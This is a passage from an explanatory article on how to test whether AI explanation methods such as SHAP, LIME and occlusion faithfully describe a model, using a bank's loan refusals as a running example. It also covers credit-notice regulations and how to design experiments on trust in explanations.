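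The tester can even change which method scores better on the same test by changing how often each input is removed. Suppose the tester measures infidelity by removing the debts, the missed payment or both, each equally often. The average error is 0.33 for occlusion and 0.17 for Shapley values. The lowest possible error is 0.11, which requires a score of one third for each problem, and neither method produces those scores. Occlusion has a lower error than Shapley values if the tester removes both problems together in less than a fifth of trials, and a higher error if the share is above a fifth.

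### Inputs unlike the training data

Most of these tests involve removing features, but a model usually needs a value in every column. Suppose the application form asks for both total debts and monthly repayments. If the tester sets the debts to zero but leaves repayments at €900 a month, the data describe an applicant who can't exist. The model will still produce an output, but nothing in its training determined what that output should be.

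Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that when a word is replaced with a usual substitute, such as zeros or random words, the change in output may show how the model extrapolates to strange inputs rather than what the word did in the original text. A feature ranking can then do well on a deletion test because it puts first the features whose removal produces the strangest inputs. Explainers such as occlusion and SHAP have the same problem, since they also remove features. If the explainer and the test use the same unrealistic substitute, their results can agree because both reflect the model's response to that substitute rather than the word's role in the original text.

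One remedy is to fill the gap with values that are plausible given the rest of the input. Sarpong and Commey contrast this "conditional" approach with the "marginal" one, which draws the missing values from a reference sample, ignoring the remaining features. The two agree only when the features are independent. The conditional approach keeps inputs realistic, but the tester has to estimate how the features depend on each other. It can also give credit to a feature that the model ignores. If people with high debts tend to change jobs often, knowing the applicant's job history changes the estimate of their debts, and therefore the expected output, even though the model never uses job history.

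Another remedy, ROAR, removes the top-ranked features from the whole data set and retrains the model, so that inputs without those features resemble its training data. But the tester then measures a different model. If the retrained model can recover the missing information from correlated features, its performance may hardly fall, even though the original relied heavily on the removed features.

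Madsen and colleagues instead change the original training. They train their language model, Steerling-8B, on text with some words masked, so masked words are among the inputs it was trained on. They count an explanation as faithful only if it predicts the effect of a change and the model's training covered changes of that kind. The requirement is sensible, although the researchers work for Guide Labs, which built Steerling-8B. Their approach doesn't help a bank whose model wasn't trained on masked applications.

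The tests disagree even when the inputs are realistic. All four combinations of the two problems are ordinary loan applications, and the table above would look the same if the bank's model had been trained on thousands of each.

### Data with a known answer

Researchers can also test an explainer on artificial data in which they know which features determine the correct label. They train a model on the data and check whether the explainer ranks those features above the rest.

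Testing an explainer on artificial data built from a known rule assumes that the model learned that rule. If the rule uses debts, but job history closely tracks debts in the data, the model may use job history instead. An explainer that faithfully reports this would fail the test, while one that names debts would pass. The tester can reduce this risk by checking the model on cases where the two features differ, or avoid it by writing the model by hand.

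Even a handwritten model may not determine what the scores should be. The bank's rule shows that the debts and the missed payment are relevant and the job is not, so occlusion is wrong to give all three the same score. But the rule doesn't determine whether the two relevant features should each get 0.5, 0.2 or one third. Success on a simple artificial rule is also limited evidence that an explainer will work on a large model with many interacting features.

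### Randomising the model's weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues proposed replacing a model's trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and recomputing the saliency map for the same input. If the map hardly changes, it doesn't depend much on the trained weights, so it can't be describing what the network learned.

Some popular methods failed, including guided backpropagation, a variant of the saliency map that passes only positive signals back through the network. After researchers randomised much of the network, the method's maps still traced the outlines of objects, as a simple edge detector would. This was an important warning at the time because a sharp outline of a bird looks like good evidence that the network recognised the bird.

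Passing the test is much weaker evidence about faithfulness than failing it. An explainer that turned the weights into meaningless scores would pass easily, because new weights would produce new scores. The result also depends on how the tester measures the similarity of two maps.

### When the criteria disagree

The bank's rule is a special case because either problem is enough for a refusal. Shanklin and colleagues built a four-feature model for which three explanations of the same output each come first on a different test. The model outputs 20 when all four features are present.

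| Scores for features 1 to 4 | Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Removing the features one at a time lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1, so the first explanation gets a perfect infidelity score. Keeping only features 1 and 2 leaves an output of 1, while keeping only features 2 and 3 leaves 7, so the second explanation scores best on sufficiency. Removing features 3 and 4 lowers the output to 1, so the third explanation scores best on comprehensiveness. The best explanation differs by metric because the features interact. Feature 1 adds 12 to the output when the other three are present, but only 1 when feature 2 is the only other feature present.

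The example proves that the criteria can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. It doesn't show how often this happens with real models, but Shanklin and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which faithfulness measures disagreed.

#### Why they disagree

Shanklin and colleagues argue that the tests measure different quantities, rather than the same quantity imperfectly. A list of feature scores could mean that each score predicts the effect of changing that feature, or only that the features are in order of importance. A rationale could mean that the output depends on the features it names, or that those features would be enough to produce it. Each reading can be accurate or inaccurate, and each needs a different test.

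Every test in their framework therefore involves three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what change in output counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. It covers only tests that alter the input of a fixed model, so it leaves out tests that retrain the model or randomise its weights.

#### Choosing a criterion

Shanklin and colleagues propose making these choices according to the explanation's purpose and the rules that govern it. Their example is the notice that American lenders must send when they refuse credit, which has to state the principal reasons. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed a way to produce such notices. Their method groups related columns into factors, compares the applicant with an approved reference applicant, uses Shapley values to divide the difference in the model's output among the factors, and names the factors with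 the largest shares.

The choice of reference applicant depends partly on the purpose of the notice. The Wells Fargo researchers illustrated their method with a profile that was favourable on every measure. Shanklin and colleagues favour a profile close to the approval threshold, because the notice has to explain why the applicant was refused instead of approved. One official example of how to select reasons also compares applicants with those at or slightly above the passing score.

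Knowing an explanation's purpose is less helpful when factors interact. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values assign 2 each to credit history and credit use, so a notice with two reasons would list late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either credit history or credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of the listed factors. If the record of credit use contained a mistake, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

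Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one would solve this problem but would fail on the simplified bank's rule, where correcting either factor alone has no effect. Shanklin and colleagues acknowledge that they have no general rule. Their proposal narrows the choice of criterion and requires the evaluator to justify that choice.

A developer who ran all three tests on the four-feature model before choosing a criterion could present any of the three explanations as the most faithful. Choosing and justifying the criterion in advance would prevent this.

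### Correlated features

Features are collinear when they carry much of the same information, as income and income tax do. Researchers can't easily tell which of them a model needs, and two equally accurate models may rely on different ones. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) claims that no ranking of collinear features can be faithful, stable and complete.

In the theorem, "faithful", "stable" and "complete" have narrow meanings. A ranking of features is faithful to a model if it puts one feature above another whenever the model's attribution score for the first is higher. It is stable if it is the same for every model the training procedure could produce, and complete if it orders every pair of features without ties. The scores are averages over many cases, not scores for a single decision. The theorem takes the scores as given, so it has no bearing on whether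 SHAP describes the model correctly.

The theorem's main premise, which the paper calls the Rashomon property, is that for any two features in a collinear group, training can produce one model that scores the first higher and another that scores the second higher.

For the proof, suppose model A gives income a higher score than income tax, and model B does the reverse. A complete ranking has to put one of them first, say income. If the ranking is stable, it also puts income first for model B. But model B gives income tax the higher score, so the ranking is not faithful to model B. If the ranking puts income tax first, the same argument shows that it is not faithful to model A.

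#### When the premise holds

The premise is plausible for features that are nearly interchangeable. If the data and the training procedure treat two features alike, each has the same chance of being ranked most important. In a simulation with 25 models and five correlated kinds of income, 43% of 6,602 refused applicants would have received a different main reason from at least one other model.

But collinearity alone does not make a ranking unstable, despite the paper's subtitle. In data from the lender Lending Club, borrowers' age and the length of their credit history had a correlation of 0.86, yet their order was stable because age contributed about three times as much as credit history. In another test, all 50 training runs gave the same ranking after Caraker and colleagues switched off random sampling in XGBoost, a program that trains boosted decision trees.

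Caraker and colleagues also trained 20 models on each of 77 public data sets. In 68% of the data sets, at least one correlated pair changed order in more than 10% of the models. This happened in 35% of the data sets with fewer than 20 features and 93% of the rest. Part of that gap is expected, because one unstable pair was enough for a data set to be counted, and data sets with more features contain many more pairs.

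#### What each way out gives up

| Property given up | What the user gets | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | The order of the features in the current model | The order may reverse when the bank retrains the model. |
| Completeness | A tie between interchangeable features | The user can't see which one the current model relied on more. |
| Faithfulness | One fixed order for all models | For interchangeable features, the order is wrong for half of the models. |

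Caraker and colleagues recommend ranking some features as tied. Their method, DASH, trains about 25 models and averages their SHAP values. In one simulation, using 25 models reduced the rate at which pairs of features changed order from 16–19% to 3–4%. The most unstable pair in a breast cancer data set still changed order with 25 models and stopped only with 50.

An average over 25 models describes how models of this kind tend to behave, but a refused applicant wants to know why one particular model refused them. Income and income tax tie in the average, but that model may have relied almost entirely on income. The paper acknowledges this limit and advises people debugging a particular model to look at that model's own SHAP values, while warning that these can be unstable.

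The choice among three properties also depends on a looser definition of faithfulness than the paper's formal one. Under the formal definition, a faithful ranking must put income first for model A and income tax first for model B, so no ranking can be both faithful and stable, even if it allows ties. A ranking with ties can be both only if faithfulness means never contradicting the model's order. The paper uses this looser definition later, when it measures how unfaithful DASH is.

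#### Has anyone checked the proof?

The authors, who describe themselves as independent researchers, wrote a version of the proof for Lean, a program that checks each logical step. Lean can confirm that a conclusion follows from the definitions, but not that the definitions match what people mean by "faithful" or that real models satisfy the assumptions. No outside researchers appear to have published a check of the paper, which dates from May 2026. The central argument is short enough for readers to check themselves, and its conclusion holds if the premise does.

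This matters more for the paper's numerical claims, which depend on further assumptions about how boosted trees choose features. One formula predicts that, at a correlation of 0.95, a model's leading feature will appear in about ten times as many decision splits as another feature in its group. In the paper's experiments, the ratio was between 1.3 and 2.6, depending on tree depth. The paper describes the formula as an order-of-magnitude prediction.

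### Features inside a model

An attribution can also score features inside a model. At each layer, a language model represents a word as a long list of numbers called activations. These are hard to interpret because one number is usually part of many unrelated patterns. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rebuild the list by adding together a few patterns, called features, from a very large collection.

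Researchers usually label a feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly. If these are all hostile film reviews, they might call it "negative review". The label describes when the feature is active, but the model might not use the feature.

*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) tested whether SHAP can identify the internal features that affect a model's output. The four-step test used GPT-2 Small, an old language model with 124 million parameters, and an autoencoder with 32,768 features.

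1. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones using the features. It was right 76% of the time.
2. They used SHAP to score each feature's influence on the probe and averaged the scores over 2,000 sentences.
3. They increased the activation of one feature at a time inside GPT-2 and measured how this changed its preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word.
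4. They compared the SHAP scores with the measured effects for 116 features that the probe used and that were active in at least 5% of sentences.

The rank correlation between the size of a feature's SHAP score and the size of its effect was 0.256. With the direction of the effect included, the correlation was −0.054, which is indistinguishable from zero. SHAP scores therefore only weakly indicated which features mattered, and they did not indicate whether those features made the output more positive or more negative. With a small neural network as the probe, the correlations were 0.279 for size alone and −0.157 with direction included.

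SHAP and two other attribution methods agreed with each other much more than with the measured effects. Their rankings correlated at 0.42 to 0.80 for the neural probe. Agreement between attribution methods is therefore poor evidence that any of them is faithful.

#### Why the result may understate SHAP

SHAP explained the probe, but Xie and Al-Moubayed deliberately measured the effects on GPT-2, since users want to know about the language model. The SHAP values were exact for the simple probe but could still describe GPT-2 poorly. As Madsen and colleagues point out, a probe can find information in the activations that the model never uses.

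The averaging also explains much of the result for direction. For the simple probe, a feature's average SHAP score is its weight in the probe multiplied by the difference between its average activation in the 2,000 sentences explained and in 100 background sentences. Both are random samples from the same collection of reviews, so the difference should be close to zero and its sign is largely due to chance. The probe's raw weights, which don't depend on this difference, correlated at 0.410 with the direction of the effects.

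SHAP scores for single sentences also matched the direction of a feature's effect better than the averaged scores did. Among active features, their correlation with the effects of switching a feature off was 0.144, compared with −0.311 for the averaged scores. The single-sentence correlation is still weak, but it suggests that the near-zero figure should not be used to judge SHAP explanations of individual outputs.

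#### Edits with a known effect

Xie and Al-Moubayed also created a partial answer key by editing sentences. They either added a clause with a clear sentiment to a neutral sentence or deleted the only word that expressed a sentiment. They checked whether SHAP gave higher scores to the features whose activation had changed. Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that a changed feature scores higher than an unchanged one, so guessing would give 0.5.

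The result was 0.792 for additions and 0.520 for deletions, so SHAP was much better at finding a signal that was present than at tracing the effect of one that was missing. GPT-2's output moved in the expected direction after 77% of the deletions, so they usually did have an effect. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features, each too small to detect.

#### Whether the features are real

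Explanations of internal features depend on the autoencoder as well as on the scores. Madsen and colleagues cite Korznikov and colleagues (2026), who found that autoencoders trained with different random seeds produce different sets of features. On some tests, including one that edits the model's activations, random autoencoders did as well as fully trained ones. An explanation that attributes an output to a "negative review" feature can therefore be wrong because the score or the label is wrong, or because the model doesn't use that feature as a unit.

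## How errors pass from the method to the screen

Before the applicant receives the letter, someone at the bank chooses an explainer, decides how often to run it, keeps the highest scores, and turns them into colours or words. Each of these steps can increase, reduce or hide errors in the scores.

### Choosing the explainer

Developers who run several explainers on one prediction often get conflicting answers. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two almost always used more than one method to understand a prediction, and 21 had often run into disagreement between methods. One of them described a loan refusal where a bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in the other.

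Nearly all interviewees thought scores from different methods were not directly comparable, because each method calculates them differently. They looked instead at which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each counted for or against the prediction. Krishna and colleagues turned these criteria into six measures.

Suppose LIME scores an applicant's debts at 0.5, a missed payment at 0.3, time in the job at −0.2 and income at 0.1, and SHAP scores them at 0.3, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. A positive score counts towards refusal. If the size of the score determines the ranking, the measures give these results:

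| Measure | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top three that both lists contain | 1 |
| Rank agreement | Share of the top three in the same position | 0.33 |
| Sign agreement | Share of the top three in both lists with the same sign | 0.67 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share of the top three with the same position and sign | 0 |
| Rank correlation | Order of all four features | 0.8 |
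| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of pairs of features in the same order | 0.83 |

The letter would be the same with either explainer if it only named the three factors, but it would differ if it also explained how the applicant's time in the job had counted.

Krishna and colleagues compared LIME, SHAP and four gradient-based methods. One of the models they explained was a neural network that used seven features, including age, race and number of earlier crimes, to reproduce the high-risk or low-risk label of COMPAS, a tool that estimates whether American defendants will reoffend. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two feature rankings were negatively correlated for multiple defendants. Chance variation between runs explains little of this disagreement, because the researchers used enough samples for the scores to stabilize. Feature agreement was higher than most of the other measures,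 but it compared the top five of only seven features, and two random lists of five would share 71% of their features on average.

Methods generally disagreed more on data with more features. For a news classifier, most pairs of methods put fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same position. On photographs, LIME and SHAP agreed closely when both scored whole regions (a rank correlation of 0.90), while two gradient-based methods that scored single pixels showed almost no agreement (0.001).

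#### How practitioners chose between explanations

In a separate study, Krishna and colleagues asked 25 people, 13 from universities and 12 from industry, how much two explanations of a COMPAS prediction disagreed and which one they would rely on. The study used 15 comparisons, one for each pair of methods, and each participant saw five. In 68% of their answers, participants said the explanations mostly or completely disagreed. The researchers had picked the examples to show different levels of agreement, so this figure is not an estimate of how often the methods disagree in practice.

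When explanations conflicted, participants chose SHAP in 66.7% of the cases that involved it. They chose gradient times input, which multiplies each feature's derivative by its value, in 7.0%. Their most common reasons were that one method was better in principle, for example because it was newer or had better theory (33%), that one explanation fitted their intuition better (32%), and that LIME and SHAP suited tabular data (23%).

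None of these reasons involves checking the explanation against the model. Choosing by intuition favours the more plausible explanation, which may not be the more faithful one. One participant noticed that gradient times input gave weight only to age and race, and suggested this could be a sign of biased data. If the model did rely on race, a developer who rejected that explanation because it looked wrong would miss the problem. The study did not measure which explanation was more faithful, so it can't show how often participants chose badly.

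Fourteen participants had encountered such disagreements in their own work. Seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve them, and two proposed measuring fidelity. The paper's headline figure, that 86% used arbitrary rules or did not know what to do, therefore refers to 12 of 14 people.

#### Later work on disagreement

Faithful explainers can give different explanations because they rest on different assumptions, as in the bank example. Even two implementations of Shapley values can give different results (Bove et al.). A company can therefore pick the explanation that suits it best, and a customer who sees only that one cannot tell from it that the others differed.

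Another approach is to show users where explanations disagree. *XALIGN* (Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues, 2026) describes a display that puts LIME and two versions of SHAP side by side, together with rules extracted from the model. When these contradict each other, the user is meant to investigate, guided by their knowledge of the field. Three specialists who tried the display found it useful for identifying influential features and for avoiding too much trust in predictions. The one without a background in explainable AI found it harder to connect the rules to the scores. The opinions of three people can help improve the design, but they don't show that users make better decisions with it. An applicant also has less knowledge to draw on than a specialist when two explanations conflict.

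### Running it once and keeping three reasons

Hwang and colleagues found that rerunning SHAP can change the top three reasons, but the bank won't notice if it runs SHAP only once. Whether the applicant is affected depends on the scores near the cut-off.

The table below shows two applicants. In both cases, a second run lowers the score for credit history by 0.01 and raises the score for time in the job by 0.01. The letter lists the top three features.

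| Feature | Close scores, run 1 | Close scores, run 2 | One dominant feature, run 1 | One dominant feature, run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debts | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Missed payment | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Credit history | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Time in job | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Income | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

For the applicant with close scores, the cut means that a change of 0.01 replaces credit history with time in the job as a reason in the letter. The other applicant gets the same letter both times, so that applicant can't see the change.

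The second applicant's top three reasons stay the same because the gap between the third and fourth scores is wide enough. If no score changes by more than e, the top three can't change as long as that gap is larger than 2e. Here e is 0.01, and the gap is 0.01 for the first applicant and 0.03 for the second. A dominant feature does not guarantee a wide gap. If debts scored 0.80 and the other four features 0.05 each, the first reason would be safe, but the choice of the other two would be arbitrary.

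The same calculation gives the chance that a single run ranks two factors in the wrong order. Suppose the scores from the first run are the true ones, and each run adds an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each score. A single run would then reverse the order of credit history and time in the job 24% of the time for the first applicant and 2% for the second.

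Cutting the list to three reasons also hides how much is left out. Both letters list three reasons without giving their share of the total score, which is 96% for the applicant with one dominant feature but only 63% for the applicant with close scores.

### Some groups get worse explanations

Explanation errors can also be more common for some groups of people than for others. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) tested this on four data sets. It defined fidelity as how well the explainer's simple stand-in reproduces the model's predictions. This is narrower than faithfulness, because a stand-in can make the same prediction as the model for different reasons.

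The table gives their results for LIME with neural networks, in percentage points of accuracy.

| Prediction | Groups | Worst group's shortfall from the average | Average gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | Sex | 6.9 | 20.6 |
| Passing the bar exam | Race (five groups) | 21.4 | 12.2 |
| Death in intensive care | Sex | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| Reoffending | Race (two groups) | 0.9 | 2.4 |

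The large gaps appeared in only two of the four data sets. When the model was a logistic regression, which LIME's linear approximation fits more easily, no figure in either column exceeded 2.4 points. A good average can therefore hide poor explanations for one group, though not with every model.

The group with the worst explanations can be the majority. With two groups, the worse group's shortfall from the overall average equals the gap between the groups multiplied by the other group's share of the data. In the income data, the shortfall of 6.9 is about a third of the 20.6 gap, so the group with worse explanations made up about two thirds of the people.

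SHAP had no gaps between groups when it used all the features, because its scores add up to the model's output for everyone. This does not show that the scores divide the output correctly among the features. When Balagopalan and colleagues limited the explanations to fewer features, gaps appeared for SHAP and grew for LIME. A bank that shortens its explanations should therefore compare groups using the shortened version.

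Refitting LIME's surrogate model with more weight on the cases it had got wrong narrowed the gaps on three data sets but not on the reoffending data. For two other kinds of explanation, using features that carried little information about a person's sex almost eliminated the accuracy gaps in the intensive care data, although some differences remained on another measure of fidelity.

Balagopalan and colleagues also simulated a law school admissions officer who uses explained predictions. As the fidelity gap between men and women grew, so did the gap in the accuracy of the officer's decisions. The researchers estimated that unequal explanations could lead to more than 200 wrong decisions among 60,000 applicants. But no real officers took part, and the assumptions about how explanations affect decisions came from experiments on a different task, so the measured fidelity gaps are much better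 evidence than the estimated number of wrong decisions.

### Turning scores into colours

Bank staff might see the scores as highlighted words or coloured bars instead of a letter. The software must then determine which score gets the strongest colour.

If the display divides every score by the largest one in the same explanation, the top feature always gets full colour. Scores of 0.80 and 0.40 then produce the same picture as scores of 0.02 and 0.01, so a very weak influence looks the same as a strong one. Rescaling also magnifies small errors in weak explanations. An error that adds 0.01 to the lower score raises its colour from 50% to 100% in the weak explanation, but only from 50% to about 51% in the strong one.

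When a display scales colours to the top score, an error in that score affects the colours of all the other words. Suppose three words have true scores of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, which give 100%, 67% and 33% of full colour. If an error doubles the first score to 0.60, the user sees no change in the first word, but the other two fade to 33% and 17% even though their scores are correct.

A fixed scale, with full colour always meaning a score of 1, avoids these problems. The weak explanation would then be almost colourless, and an error of 0.01 would be too faint to see. But real differences between small scores would be equally faint.

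Some displays also average the scores before colouring them. Kathirgamanathan and colleagues group cases by the value of a feature and colour each group by the feature's average score, red for a positive contribution and blue for a negative one. Averaging reduces random errors but can also cancel out real effects. If a feature scores 0.3 for half of a group and −0.3 for the other half, the average is zero and the feature appears to have had no influence.

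### Turning scores into sentences

A sentence that explains a score leaves out some of the score's information and often adds information the score doesn't contain. A score of 0.22 for debts means the debts contributed to the refusal. The sentence "Your debts are above 40% of your income" adds a threshold, which must come from elsewhere, such as the bank's lending policy. If the model responds to debts above 35%, an applicant who reduces them to 39% may be refused again for the same reason, even though the explainer's score was right.

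Sentences can also misstate the direction of a feature's effect. Krishna and colleagues note that lists of top features usually rank scores by size and ignore the sign. In the earlier LIME example, time in the job had the third-largest score by size, but the score was negative, so it counted in the applicant's favour. A template that turned the top three features into reasons for refusal would wrongly include it. The bank can prevent this by ranking only the features that counted towards the refusal.

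Other errors disappear in the wording. If a rerun changes the score for debts from 0.22 to 0.21 but not its rank, the sentence in the letter stays the same. The wording also hides how much each reason mattered, unless the letter adds the sizes of the scores or some measure of uncertainty. A mistake in a fixed template recurs every time, so a reviewer can find it more easily than a mistake in text that a language model writes about its own answer.

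### Misreading a faithful explanation

Users can draw false conclusions even when the scores are faithful and the display is accurate. Xuan, Small and colleagues tested this in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* with 200 people in the United Kingdom, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. The model, either a logistic regression or a decision tree, predicted whether a person had a high risk of a chronic disease. Both types of model were simple enough for the researchers to guarantee faithful explanations.

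Each participant saw four types of explanation and judged two statements about each as "true", "false" or "cannot infer". The explanation gave enough information to judge one statement but not the other, for which the correct answer was "cannot infer".

| Explanation | What it shows | What it does not show | Correct about what it shows | Recognised what it does not show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision surface | How changing two features would affect the prediction | Whether those two features matter most | 85% | about 24% |
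| Feature importance | How much the model relies on each feature overall | Whether a feature raises or lowers the risk | 68% | about 20% |
| Counterfactual | A change to the person's data that would reverse the prediction | Whether the features in it matter most | 53% | 39% |
| Model architecture | The model's equation or tree | The combined impact of features | 50% | about 27% |

In the study, the two types of explanation that participants understood best were also the ones they most often read too much into. Participants rated these two as easier to understand, so asking users whether an explanation is clear would not reveal the problem. Those who misread feature importance were more confident in their answers than those who recognised its limits.

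The same mistake could easily happen with a loan. An applicant who learns that the bank would have approved the loan if they had earned €3,000 a month may conclude that income was the most important factor, but the explanation shows only that this change would have been enough.

The test may overstate how often people misread explanations. Participants chose "cannot infer" for an average of 1.9 of the eight statements, although it was correct for four, so some may have been reluctant to choose it. Some statements also matched common knowledge. One was that the model would predict a higher risk of diabetes if a person's body mass index and insulin increased, and a participant could have agreed without inferring this from the chart. But using outside knowledge to fill a gap in an explanation is also a mistake if the model works differently.

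### What people are owed when a bank refuses credit

American lenders must notify applicants of their decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If they refuse, they must either give specific reasons or tell the applicant about the right to receive them. According to a summary of the rule by the trade body America's Credit Unions, it isn't enough to say that the applicant failed to meet internal standards or reach a qualifying credit score.

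Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB)'s official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored. A lender that uses a scoring system may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. The CFPB sets no fixed number of reasons but considers more than four unlikely to help.

These requirements are hard to meet together for the applicant with five nearly equal scores. All five factors are arguably principal reasons, so a letter that lists three leaves out two that mattered about as much.

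The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so the notice may say "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". This avoids implying a false threshold, but leaves the applicant to guess what needs to change.

The interpretation does not mention stability. It allows lenders to compare an applicant's points for each factor with the average for either people who just passed or all applicants, or to use another method that gives substantially similar results. Suppose an applicant gets 20 points for credit history and 25 for debts. If people who just passed average 30 and 40, debts come first because they have the larger shortfall. If all applicants average 50 and 45, credit history comes first.

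These examples assume that each factor has its own points, which many machine learning models don't provide. The CFPB issued a circular in 2022 about notices for decisions based on complex algorithms, but its *Withdrawn Guidance* lists the circular as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. The duty to give reasons comes from the regulation, so it did not end with the circular.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk AI systems, which include most systems for assessing a person's creditworthiness. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation that used the system must then explain clearly and meaningfully the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements.

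The Act as adopted in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the start date for this right. The right covers only high-risk systems, so anyone who wants to use it should also check whether the rules that define those systems apply yet. Article 86 does not prescribe an explainer or a number of reasons, or require a second run to produce the same explanation.

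## Designing a test of trust and task performance

An error in an explanation may not affect the person who reads it. To find out whether it does, researchers need an experiment in which similar people see explanations with and without the error. Before the experiment starts, they have to decide on the research question, the error to test, the comparison groups, the measures, the sample size and the analysis.

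Suppose the bank runs such an experiment with its loan officers. Each officer reads old applications whose outcomes the bank knows, sees the AI's advice and its reasons, and then approves or refuses the loan.

### The question

The research question should specify the error, the outcome and the people being studied. For example, when an AI's advice is wrong, do loan officers follow it more often if its explanation is unfaithful? A question like "Do bad explanations damage trust?" is too vague to test. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), a survey of experiments, advises researchers to state which definition of trust they use and to separate trust in one interaction from a general attitude towards AI.

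The task must also give people a reason to use the explanation. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) points out that people who can check the AI's answer by solving the problem themselves don't need one. To avoid this, Sadeghi, Pöttgen and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining the Unexplainable*, chose predictions that most people find hard to check (stroke risk, rain the next day and whether water is safe to drink) and left out clear-cut cases. But a task can be too hard. A loan officer who has no idea whether an applicant will repay has no good grounds for overriding the AI. A short pilot without the AI shows whether people can do part of the task by themselves.

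### The explanation error

To test the effect of faithfulness, researchers need explanations that differ only in how accurately they describe the model. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this with artificial data in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*. Their 200 participants saw curves, each with a short peak or valley that determined whether a simulated AI put the curve in class A or class B. The rest of the curve rose and fell at random by similar amounts, so people couldn't easily find the deciding stretch by eye. Coloured highlighting marked the stretch that the AI had supposedly used. For one group, it was in the right place. For three other groups, the researchers shifted it so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it covered the right stretch, without changing the colours, smoothness or noise.

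Stability needs a different set-up, because someone who sees one explanation can't know that a second run would have produced a different one. Researchers can show the same officer the explanations from two runs for one application. To study changes that users never notice, they can instead show each officer the explanation from one randomly chosen run and check whether officers who saw different reasons made different decisions. Saved runs from a real stability test are better than invented ones because their errors are realistic in size.

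Researchers should measure the error in what participants see, because if an error doesn't change the display, the researchers will be comparing identical screens.

#### Varying AI errors separately

Suppose the officers see 40 applications and the AI is right about 30 of them. A balanced design spreads the unfaithful reasons evenly over right and wrong advice.

| | Faithful reasons | Unfaithful reasons |
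|---|---|---|
| **Advice right** | 15 cases | 15 cases |
| **Advice wrong** | 5 cases | 5 cases |

If all ten wrong recommendations came with unfaithful reasons and all the right ones with faithful reasons, officers might override the wrong advice just because the reasons looked odd. The researchers would not be able to tell whether the officers had noticed a bad recommendation or a bad explanation.

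The AI's overall accuracy matters too. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) combined three classifiers, with accuracies of 97%, 76% and 3%, with three displays, which showed no explanation, a high-fidelity explanation or a random one. Random explanations affected reported trust differently depending on the classifier, so a study with only one classifier could have reached a different conclusion.

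A nearly perfect AI makes over-reliance hard to measure. At 95% accuracy, 40 applications include only two wrong recommendations, so an officer's measured over-reliance can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. The system in Sadeghi and colleagues' experiment was right in only half of the cases. This provides plenty of wrong advice, but most systems that a bank would buy are more accurate.

All groups should also receive the same information about the AI's accuracy and see the same successes and failures. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier experiments in which both a model's stated accuracy and the accuracy people observed affected their trust.

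#### Synthetic and realistic tasks

In a synthetic task, the researchers know what drives the AI's output because they wrote the rule. They can set the faithfulness of an explanation precisely instead of estimating it with tests that may disagree. Participants also have no previous knowledge to rely on, whereas in a bird-identification task someone might succeed despite a poor explanation because they recognise the bird.

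This design sacrifices realism. Baer and colleagues used one simple rule and one kind of error, a shifted highlight, while a real explainer may produce scattered errors or the same error every time. Their AI was also always right, so the experiment could not test what happens when a faithful explanation exposes a bad rule.

Synthetic tasks also remove much of the effect of plausibility. A loan officer may accept a false reason because it sounds like good banking practice, but no part of an abstract curve seems more sensible than another. An experiment with curves can show whether people learn from accurate explanations, but it provides little evidence of how often loan officers believe false ones that sound convincing.

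A compromise is to use realistic loan applications with a simple model written by hand, so that the officers can use their experience. The choice of participants also matters. Of the 22 experiments on appropriate reliance that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used people without expertise in the task, and seven simulated the AI.

### The comparison groups

The bank's study needs four groups, all of which see the same applications and advice. One group sees no explanation, one sees a placebo explanation, one sees faithful reasons and one sees unfaithful reasons. A placebo explanation looks like an explanation but carries no information about the model.

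| Comparison | What a difference would show |
|---|---|
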